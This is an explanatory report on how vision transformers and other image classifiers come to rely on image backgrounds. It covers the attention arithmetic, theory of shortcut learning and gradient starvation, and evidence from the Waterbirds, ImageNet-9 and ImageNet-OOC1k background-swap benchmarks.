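# Background shortcuts in vision transformers: evidence, failures and attention-based remedies

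## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what a background shortcut is

Image classification means giving a photograph a label, such as "cow" or "basketball", from a fixed list. A vision transformer is a neural network that does this by cutting the photograph into small squares and repeatedly mixing information between them. Researchers train such networks on large collections of labelled photographs. The best known is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The label names one object, but the network receives the whole picture, including the grass, water or furniture that often appears with the object. A network can learn to use these surroundings as evidence for the label. It then does well on photographs that resemble its training data but makes errors when a familiar object appears in an unusual place.

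Other image classifiers have the same weakness. This report focuses on vision transformers because they compute numerical weights between parts of the image. These weights are often a poor record of what the network used, partly because of how the network works, but they are easily mistaken for a good one.

### From pixels to a label

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues set out the standard design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network divides an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, yields 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in a 14 by 14 grid.

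Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce a vector, the patch's token, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid. It also puts a class token, often written CLS, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so at first it holds no information about the image. It gathers information from the patches as all 197 tokens pass through the layers (12 in the "Base" version). A classifier then turns the class token's final state into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

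Some vision transformers use average pooling instead of a class token. They average the 196 patch tokens after the last layer and classify the result. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two designs work about equally well when each has a suitable learning rate, the step size used in training.

Inside each layer, self-attention mixes the tokens, and then a small network processes every token separately. The layer adds both results to what the token already held. The formula for self-attention comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

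$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

From every token the network computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked up, one row per token. The entry in row i and column j of QKᵀ is a score for how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains why the formula divides these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key. If the entries have a variance of roughly one, the dot product of a query and a key has a variance of about d. Without the division, longer vectors would give larger scores, and early in training the softmax could place almost all the weight on a single token.

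Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values. The Base version runs 12 such operations, called heads, side by side in every layer, each with its own matrices and d = 64.

### How much weight the background receives

Suppose the object covers 40 of the 196 patches and the background covers the other 156. If the class token's scores in a single head are all equal, the background receives 156/196, or about 80%, of the weight the class token gives to patches, only because it covers more of them.

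Now let every object patch have a score higher by 1. Each of them counts e ≈ 2.72 times as much as a background patch, and the background's share is

$$\frac{156}{156 + 40e} \approx 0.59$$

So the background still has about 59% of the weight, although the head gives the object clearly higher scores. If the object's score is higher by 3, the background's share falls to about 16%. The object and background get equal weight at a gap of roughly 1.36, and the background's share falls to 1% at a gap of about 6.

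Softmax never gives exactly zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. Language models produce exact zeros by masking the scores of later words, so that a word can draw only on itself and the words before it. The standard vision transformer has no such mask, so it always puts some weight on the background, and this is not a sign of a fault.

A convolutional network, the older type of image classifier, computes each new value from a small neighbourhood and repeats the same computation across the image, so it combines information from distant regions only after several layers. Self-attention connects all patches from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far the attention weights reach and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches. Murata and Hotta (2026) argue in *SVD-ViT*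 that because of this global mixing, the transformer has nothing built in that encourages it to keep object and background apart, whereas the locality of a convolutional network gives some encouragement. Convolutional networks also make errors when the background changes, so their locality is at most a partial safeguard.

### Background shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

The foreground is the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object, and the background is every other pixel. If the label is "bearskin", a tall fur cap, the soldier wearing the cap is therefore part of the background. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) covered the labelled object and checked which class the classifier still signalled at the remaining positions. For a few ImageNet classes, the signal stayed at nearly 100%. It tended to coincide with players and the court for "basketball", and with military uniforms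 for "bearskin".

Using such cues isn't wrong in itself, and people also recognise objects faster in their expected settings. It becomes a problem when a model learns a rule that works only in those settings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a learned rule that gives correct answers on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on images that differ systematically from those. A model using a shortcut can therefore score well on an ordinary benchmark. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the location instead of the shape. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing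 once the shapes could appear in the other corners.

A background shortcut is a learned rule that predicts the label from the background and fails when the object appears outside its usual scene. The standard example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. A test set full of cows on grass can't expose this shortcut, because a classifier that detects grass gives the same answers there as one that detects cows.

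Average accuracy hides the problem even when some beach cows are present, as long as they are rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divide the images into groups, one for each combination of label and background. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

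$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

Waterbirds is a set of images made by pasting photographed birds onto land and water scenes. In one set of experiments, a standard model reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

Researchers still report both figures, but the lower one, worst-group accuracy, depends on how they drew the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the smallest group, for example by altering which bird species it contained, but kept the group's definition. The worst-group accuracy of one existing method, which had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data, dropped by about 34.7%. A good score therefore applies to the combinations in the test and may not carry over to a different mix of images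 within the same group.

### Four meanings of "the model attends to the background"

Papers on vision transformers use this phrase, or something close to it, for at least four findings:

1. Attention weight: the class token gives much of its weight to tokens at background positions.
2. Similarity: the class token's final vector points in nearly the same direction as tokens at background positions.
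3. Attribution: a method that estimates how much each region contributed to the prediction assigns a large share to background pixels.
4. Changed prediction: the model's output changes when someone alters the background pixels and leaves the object as it was.

A model depends on what the background contains if different background content would change its prediction. The only direct evidence of this is a prediction that changes when the background is replaced. Attention weights, similarities and attributions describe how the model processes one unaltered image, so they do not show what it would have predicted with a different background.

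Attention weights can mislead for two reasons. First, a token contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, so a large weight changes little if the value vector is tiny or nearly the same for every image. Second, a token at a background position doesn't necessarily hold background content, because after one round of self-attention it already contains a mixture from the whole image.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large model had vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These large tokens were mostly in uniform background areas. They had lost much of the information about their own patch and carried information about the whole image. The class token gives them a lot of attention. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced them to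 a few neurons and edited those neurons to make the large tokens appear at chosen positions. The attention moved with them. When the researchers moved the large tokens into an extra token outside the image, two models kept their ImageNet accuracy of 71.3% and 76.4%, so the storage space didn't have to be in the background. The network did need that space, because silencing the neurons reduced the smaller model's accuracy by about 20%.

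Researchers disagree somewhat about what the large tokens store. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, link them to background texture. Yet removing the most active features from these tokens lowered the similarity between the original image representation and the altered one by only 0.31%. The experiment covers one layer of the small version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Darcet and colleagues had found such outliers only in the three largest versions, so the two studies may not be describing quite the same phenomenon.

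Similarity to the class token has the same weakness. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored every patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, and found that most high-scoring patches were background. They then masked the highest-scoring patches in the input image. Accuracy held up even with 70% of the patches masked, and rose slightly at some settings, which suggests that the model didn't rely on what those patches showed. Masking the lowest-scoring patches instead cut accuracy by up to 60%. Shi and colleagues say the model uses background patches as shortcuts, but they use the term differently from the definition above. They mean that information about the object has spread into background tokens, and that the class token resembles those tokens. The test doesn't rule out background shortcuts as defined above, because the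 masking left some background in place and the images were ordinary ImageNet photographs.

A network can also hold information that it no longer uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes. In the final layers, a simple classifier could recover the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, and background tokens held it as well. Replacing the object tokens in those layers with tokens from an image with a different count no longer changed the transformer's answer.

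Attributions come closer to answering the question because they estimate influence, but they are only estimates, and they vary by method. This is true of relevance maps, which combine attention weights with gradients, as well as simpler techniques. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) checked four methods by changing the input, deleting its 196 patches one by one, once from the most important down and once from the least important up. A good method should produce a large gap between the two curves. On ImageNet the gap ranged from 0.27 to 0.38, so the methods did not rank the patches equally well.

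Changing tokens inside the network also tests dependence, but on the tokens rather than on the pixels at their positions. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about the order of two coloured squares in an image. Swapping the tokens of the two squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the tokens of the background strips around them did. The model depended on tokens at background positions for information about the order of the squares.

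Testing whether a model depends on background content requires changing the background itself. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into increasingly unrelated scenes and tested 35 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related scenes, and the decline remained after they accounted for the object's size and placement. Such controls matter because pasting leaves visible edges and odd proportions, and a model may react to those instead of the scene. Comparing pasted images with each other, as Bersch and colleagues did, is safer than comparing a pasted image with the original photograph.

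## Why training on image labels rewards use of the background

Training can work exactly as designed and still produce a classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them. For each training photograph, the network outputs a probability for every label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss. The label "cow" applies to the whole photograph, and the loss does not depend on which patches the network used to predict it. Any region that helps to predict the label can therefore lower the loss.

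### What the background is worth

An idealised task has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, in equal numbers. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "waterbird" to the probability of "landbird". Zero means the two are equally likely, and positive values favour "waterbird".

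Write f for the features of the bird and b for the background. If the two are unrelated among birds of the same class, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{water}\mid f,b)}{P(\text{land}\mid f,b)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{water})}{P(\text{land})} + \ln\frac{P(f\mid \text{water})}{P(f\mid \text{land})} + \ln\frac{P(b\mid \text{water})}{P(b\mid \text{land})}$$

Here "water" and "land" stand for the two classes of bird. The first term is zero because the classes are equally common. A water background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94, and a land background contributes about −2.94.

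If a waterbird is partly hidden, its own features might give only +2, which alone corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for "waterbird". A water background raises the total to 4.94 and the probability to 0.99. A land background lowers the total to −0.94 and the probability to about 0.28, so the classifier predicts "landbird".

That answer is wrong for this bird, but the rule that produced it is the best one available for the training images. Among waterbirds with the same evidence, adding the background cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.007 for the 95% on water and raises it to 1.27 for the 5% on land, so the average falls from 0.127 to 0.070.

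A rule that uses only the background is also right on 95% of the training images. If it always gives a probability of 0.95 to the kind of bird that usually appears on that background, its average loss is 0.199, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A network can therefore remove about 70% of its initial loss before it has learned anything about birds. The same rule scores 50% on a balanced test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and 0% on the mismatched images alone.

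The ideal combined rule is much safer than this. The background can overturn the bird's evidence only when that evidence is weaker than 2.94, meaning the bird alone would give a probability below 95%. The rule should therefore recognise a duck in plain view against any background. Trained networks also fail on clearly visible objects, so the background's value as evidence can't fully explain their failures.

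### Why gradient descent may favour the easier feature

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied the case in which the object fully determines the label, so the background adds no information. A linear classifier was trained on 1,000 artificial examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, matched it in 90% of examples but was ten times larger. The other 298 were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

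Training favours the shortcut because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin, which is the score in favour of the correct label. In a linear model that can separate the classes, training approaches the solution that gives every example at least a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut number is large, a small weight on it gives enough margin on the 90% of examples where it is right. The classifier gets the rest right by fitting their noise, in effect memorising them. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut counts for more than the true feature if the mismatched examples make up less than a tenth of the data and both the shortcut's scale and the number of noise dimensions are large enough. They also proved that a linear classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the true feature, provided there are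 more examples than dimensions.

A second mechanism is that once the network has learned to use the background, most images contribute little to learning about the birds. With two classes, each example affects the weights in proportion to one minus the probability the network gives its correct label. At the start, that factor is 0.5. Once the background alone gives a probability of 0.95, the factor falls to 0.05, so images whose background matches their label, which are nearly all of them, have a tenth of their original influence.

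*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect for two features whose learning is linked. It proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class tasks and very wide networks, whose weights change so little in training that the output is nearly a linear function of them. In an accompanying experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical direction. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation, which limit overfitting, did not correct this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same wide-network approximation to prove that networks learn the spurious feature faster early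 in training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid that approximation in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither predicts the label alone, while a third input matches the label most of the time. A two-layer network learns to use the third input first, and its weight on that input grows exponentially. Examples where the third input matches the label then have such large margins that learning slows down, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on these matched examples and to 0% on mismatched ones, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

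This theorem requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, such as the 5% in the bird example, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, but it is more encouraging. It suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it also keeps the shortcut.

None of these proofs covers transformers, and they all assume that the shortcut is in some sense simpler or stronger than the true feature. This assumption is plausible when the shortcut is blue water and the true feature is the shape of a beak, but only experiments on images can confirm it.

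### The case for using context

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling every link between object and background "spurious", because some photographs can't be identified without their context. A dog may be recognisable as a particular dog only because its owners are standing next to it. They give two examples using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified a photograph of a car as a "plug" when it was cropped tightly to the object, but as a "car", at 80%, when the whole image was used. Cropping corrected the error in the other photograph, of an apple, which CLIP classified as a tennis ball, at 89%, when whole and as an apple, at 99%, when cropped.

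They also cite an experiment in which Taesiri and colleagues trained one classifier on objects and another on backgrounds, using part of ImageNet. The background classifier was right on nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. Bersch and colleagues found that removing the natural context lowered models' performance by 12 to 16 percentage points.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument for linear regression on Gaussian data with a penalty on large weights, a common form of regularisation. In its thought experiment, the boat in a photograph is replaced with an unrelated object while the blue background is kept. The model depends on the background to the extent that its output still varies with the original label. The penalty that gives the lowest error on new data from the same source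 always lies in a range where the model depends on the background to some extent, and where a stronger penalty would increase that dependence. So a developer who tunes a model for ordinary test accuracy may also be tuning it to use the background.

In Bombari and Mondelli's model, the dependence is zero on average when there is no penalty and there are more examples than weights. Puli and colleagues' classifier used the shortcut even without a penalty. The results differ because Bombari and Mondelli used squared error, which sets a fixed target for each output, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows.

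Human vision uses context too. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, showed 12 people photographs for 80 milliseconds each and asked them to name the foreground object. They named 77.4% correctly when the scene suited the object, such as a priest in a church, and 56.0% when it didn't, such as a priest on a football field. Part of that gap could have come from matching colours or shapes, but a gap remained in a second experiment with grey images and objects of similar shape, where the figures were 63.0% and 49.7%.

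Using the background also leads people to make mistakes. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) compared suitable and unsuitable scenes with a neutral baseline of scrambled textures. Unsuitable scenes lowered accuracy, but suitable scenes did not raise it significantly, although an earlier study from the same group had found both effects. People seem to cope better than machines. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, both were less accurate on full scenes than on closely cropped objects, but the drop was smaller for people.

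### When it becomes an error

The bird example shows when the argument for context fails. Suppose the evidence from each bird has a strength of exactly 2 in one direction or the other, and that direction is right 88% of the time. Because the background's evidence is stronger, at 2.94, the combined rule always follows the background, so it is right as often as birds appear in their usual place. If more than 88% of them do, the combined rule beats looking at the bird alone. Below 88% it does worse, and at 50% it is no better than chance.

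Using the background is a mistake when objects and scenes are less strongly paired where the model is used than they were in training. It is also a mistake when the model gives the background more weight than even the training data justify, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. Even a well-calibrated rule may be unacceptable if errors on rare combinations of object and scene have serious consequences, because the same reliance on the background that improves average accuracy causes those errors.

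The model can avoid this without discarding the background. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes correcting the background's weight for each new setting. In the bird example, this would mean replacing 2.94 with the value that fits the new place, which is zero if the backgrounds are balanced. The paper proves that this is possible without new labels. The model's predictions from the stable feature, here the bird, serve as provisional labels for relearning how the background relates to the label. This requires that the bird carry some information about the label, and that bird and background be unrelated within each class. Training on images with swapped backgrounds is a blunter approach, which pushes the background's weight towards zero everywhere.

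### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to plant a 95% correlation in real photographs. The birds come from an existing collection of photographs, and the backgrounds are oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, list the sizes of the four training groups:

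| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, unlike in the idealised example. This imbalance adds about −1.2 to the log-odds of "waterbird". The half-hidden waterbird on land now has only about a 0.11 probability of being called a waterbird. A landbird on water is still narrowly classified as a landbird if the bird itself provides equally strong evidence. Waterbirds on land are therefore the hardest group, because both the background and the class imbalance count against them.

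In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. But Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land then count for 1.2% of the average, and classifying by background alone scores 95%. Their standard model, a convolutional network, scores 97.3%, only 2.3 points higher.

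Accuracy during training gives some evidence that the same network learned the background first and the birds later. After one pass through the training data, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of the background-only rule. After 300 passes, its worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%.

### Are transformers more robust?

Ghosal and Li took vision transformers and convolutional networks that had already been trained on a larger image collection (pre-training) and trained them further on Waterbirds (fine-tuning). They first compared models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which they put at 12.8 million images. The Base version of the standard vision transformer, with 86 million parameters, reached 89.3% accuracy in its worst group, compared with 85.5% for the Small version and 71.7% for the Tiny version. The best of three convolutional networks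 from the BiT family had 211 million parameters and reached 80.5%.

They also tested how much the models depend on the background by placing the same bird on land and on water. When the Base transformer classified the first image of a pair correctly, it gave the second image the same label 93.9% of the time. An earlier version of the study (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) gives 92.9% for the largest BiT network. The two models are only one point apart on this measure, although their worst-group accuracies differ by almost nine points. The test used 11,788 pairs, the same as the number of photographs in the original bird collection, so it probably included birds that the models had seen in training.

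Pre-training data affected worst-group accuracy more than the type of network did. The table gives this accuracy after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and on the standard ImageNet, which is about a tenth of the size. DeiT-III and Swin are transformers, and BiT and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-21k | Standard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 86 | 82.5% | 69.6% |
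| DeiT-III-Small | 22 | 76.2% | 65.1% |
| Swin-Base | 87 | 87.5% | 61.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 28 | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| BiT-R50x3 | 211 | 80.5% | 60.3% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 24 | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 76.7% | 66.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28 | 69.6% | 63.2% |

The bigger model in each family does better when pre-trained on the larger collection, but size helps less reliably with the smaller one, where the largest BiT network does worse than the smallest. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had found that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed to fit its training data perfectly can worsen performance on rare groups even as the average improves. Ghosal and Li conclude that large-scale pre-training can offset larger models' tendency to memorise.

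Ghosal and Li found that pre-training does more than supply better descriptions of birds. When they froze the pre-trained networks and trained only a final linear classifier, the Base transformer's worst-group accuracy was 68.3%, the same as the largest BiT network's. The transformer reached 89.3% when all its weights could change. They attribute the rest of the benefit to how well transformers generalise from the few mismatched images. The training results are consistent with this, since the Base and Small transformers and all three BiT networks classified every training image correctly and differed only on new ones.

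Without pre-training, the Base transformer still reached 100% training accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.1%. Its average accuracy was 72.9%, close to the 77% it would get by always predicting "landbird", so the unequal class sizes may explain the poor results as much as the background does.

The evidence comparing transformers with convolutional networks is weaker than the evidence that pre-training data matter. In the 2022 version of their study, Ghosal and colleagues reported 44.6% worst-group accuracy for DeiT-B, a transformer pre-trained on standard ImageNet, and 60.3% for the largest BiT network. They concluded that transformers are less robust when pre-training data are limited. The 2023 version omits this conclusion and replaces DeiT-B with DeiT-III-Base, which is about the same size and was pre-trained on the same images but scored 69.6%. The 25-point difference between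 these two transformers is larger than most of the differences between transformers and convolutional networks in the study.

A fine-tuning recipe can also favour one type of network over another. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, lowered the worst-group accuracy of the smallest BiT network from 75.1% to 40.8% but raised that of DeiT-III-Small from 76.2% to 77.6%.

Vision transformers and convolutional networks also both need counterexamples, which are training images whose background doesn't match the label's usual one. Ghosal and Li cut the training set to a quarter of its size, which left 13 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.7% for DeiT-III-Base and from 80.5% to 62.1% for the largest BiT network. With a tenth of the training set, which had 5 waterbirds on land, DeiT-III-Base fell to 60.6% and the BiT network to 52.2%.

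## Experiments that replace or remove the background

The most direct way to test whether a classifier depends on the background is to keep the object and change everything around it. Early experiments instead separated the two completely. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2017), Zhu, Xie and Yuille trained some neural networks only on the objects in photographs and others only on the backgrounds. Given only a background, the networks named the missing object far more often than people did, though people did better when given only the object. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of evidence about objects, but we can't tell from this experiment whether a network trained on whole photographs uses it.

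### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary networks on ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect, vehicle and fish. The test set has 450 photographs per class, and seven altered versions of it mix objects and backgrounds in different ways.

Three versions remove the object. One paints its bounding box black, another fills the box with a repeated strip of the surrounding background, and the third blackens only the object itself, which leaves its shape visible. Xiao and colleagues used a strip instead of a network that fills in missing regions because such a network might have learned to put an insect back on a flower. A fourth version shows the object on black. The last three paste the cut-out object onto a background from a different photograph, taken from the same class ("Mixed-Same"), a random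 class ("Mixed-Rand"), or the next class in the list ("Mixed-Next").

Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly classified roughly 40 to 50% of the test images, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how much ordinary networks depend on the background, Xiao and colleagues subtracted accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting should largely cancel out. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained either on all of ImageNet or on only the nine broad classes.

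| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only, box filled with a strip | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class (Mixed-Same) | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class (Mixed-Rand) | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Gap between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The first network loses 13.9 points when its objects move to other backgrounds from the same class, and another 6.0 when the backgrounds come from random classes (Mixed-Rand). The total drop of 19.9 points from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand therefore overstates the effect of misleading backgrounds, because much of it occurs even when the new background matches the object's class.

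The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for five trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why training on ImageNet narrows the gap. Finer labels reduced it by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and more images of the same classes barely changed it, so the researchers left the question open.

They also estimate that a network trained on the original images needs the background for about 35% of them, meaning that it classifies the original image correctly but gets it wrong when the object is pasted onto a random background. Some of those errors must come from the pasting itself, so the true share is probably lower.

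A search for the most damaging backgrounds found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. A single insect background did this to 52% of the objects that weren't insects. These are worst cases, so the gap is a better guide to the effect of an arbitrary change of scene.

The cut-out objects were still recognisable. A network trained on Mixed-Rand images, where the background is unrelated to the label, scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the object. Because it was trained on pasted objects, part of its advantage may be familiarity with cut edges. It was less accurate than the other network on the original photographs.

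### From two kinds of mismatch to a graded scale

In ImageNet-9, a background either matches the object's class or doesn't. Bersch and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, instead ranks every pairing of object and background by how mismatched the two are, so researchers can test whether recognition gets steadily worse as the mismatch grows.

The researchers started from ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. To make an empty scene, a person marked the region to remove, and an inpainting network filled it with plausible image content. Fully automatic inpainting often left repeated textures or remnants of the object, so the researchers repeated the process where necessary and kept only scenes that passed visual inspection. This produced 1,137 scenes, about half of them natural and most of the rest roads, rooms and other human surroundings. The objects came from a library of 12,321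 cut-outs in 918 classes.

For the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues combined 260 of the scenes with up to four cut-outs per class to make 953,862 composites. They scaled each object to about half the width or height of the scene and placed it at random, so its size and position did not depend on how well it suited the scene.

The distance between object and scene comes from the last layer of trained classifiers. This layer holds a list of weights for each class, written u_i for class i, and multiplies it with the image's final vector to get that class's score. If the weights of two classes point in nearly the same direction, the same images give both classes high scores. The distance between classes i and j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their weights:

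$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for five vision transformers and five convolutional networks, put them on a common scale and averaged them. Each scene takes the class of the object it originally contained, so the nearest classes for a scene that once showed a hen are other birds. The scale therefore describes the scenery only indirectly, and two similar fields would get different rankings if one had contained a hen and the other a tractor.

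### Results for 35 models

Bersch and colleagues first tested objects and scenes separately. The loss of 12 to 16 points without natural context, mentioned above, was about the same on plain black, plain white and random noise backgrounds, so it doesn't seem to come from one particular colour or pattern.

When researchers removed the object and left only the background, six representative models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. In the full set of 35 models, the best had the correct class among their five highest-scoring answers for up to about 40% of scenes. About 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Some other wrong answers, such as "seashore" for a coast, described what was visible and count as errors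 only because the benchmark expects the removed object.

When object and scene appeared together, accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, and was on average 14.5 points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 nearest. In a statistical model fitted to single images, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 3.7% for every 100 steps down the ranking, or roughly 30% over the whole ranking. In a vision transformer, some of these errors occurred even though many individual patch tokens still indicated the right object.

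The decline is an average over scenes, and many scenes don't follow it. Bersch and colleagues calculated how closely accuracy tracked distance for each of the 260 scenes. The relationship was negative or flat for 184 scenes and positive for 76, 25 of them strongly. On these backgrounds, the models recognised unrelated objects more often than related ones. Natural scenes mostly produced the expected decline, while human surroundings more often produced the reverse, possibly because few kinds of object are likely on a coral reef but almost anything could be on a table. Bersch and colleagues present this kind of explanation only as a hypothesis.

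### Could pasting explain the decline?

Visible edges and odd proportions matter here only if they get worse with distance. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, including the object's size, position and outline complexity. None had a correlation with distance larger than 0.027. The area of the bounding box made the largest estimated contribution, 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

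They then adjusted for several properties at once. Adding placement, size and the average difficulty of each scene left the slope almost unchanged. Adding the average difficulty of each cut-out reduced it by about a third, which suggests that harder objects tended to be more distant from the scenes. The adjusted drop between the nearest and most distant classes was 9.9 points. This is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of mismatch than the unadjusted 14.5, though adjusting for difficulty could also remove part of the real effect.

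Sharp changes in brightness or colour at the object's edge had almost no effect on the slope in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. The slope remained negative for all 35 models under every adjustment. The controls can't rule out that particular objects and scenes look better together, for instance because the light comes from the same side.

### Is the distance measure circular?

The scale measures distance using classifiers, and it might predict errors only because it was built from some of the models being tested. Eight of the 35 tested models had contributed to the scale. The average drop was 15.4 points for those eight, 17.2 points for six others from the same two families of convolutional networks, and 13.3 points for the 21 models from other families.

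Bersch and colleagues also ranked the composites separately by each contributing classifier's distances. If the effect were circular, a model would decline more on its own scale than on the others. For seven of the eight models, the difference averaged only 0.3 points. ResNet-101 was the exception, dropping 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the rest. But its scale also produced a 20.5-point drop in the other 34 models, so the scale itself seems unusual, rather than how ResNet-101 fits it.

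A stronger test used three networks that had learned from images without labels, with only a new last layer trained on each. Distances from these layers gave drops of 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points. The new layers were trained with ImageNet labels, so the scale still depends on ImageNet's classes.

Bersch and colleagues did not find the same steady decline when they measured distance by the similarity of example images, the similarity of class names according to CLIP's text network, or the number of steps between classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. In all three cases, average accuracy first fell and then rose again at large distances. The steady decline therefore does not hold for every measure of how unrelated two things are in meaning.

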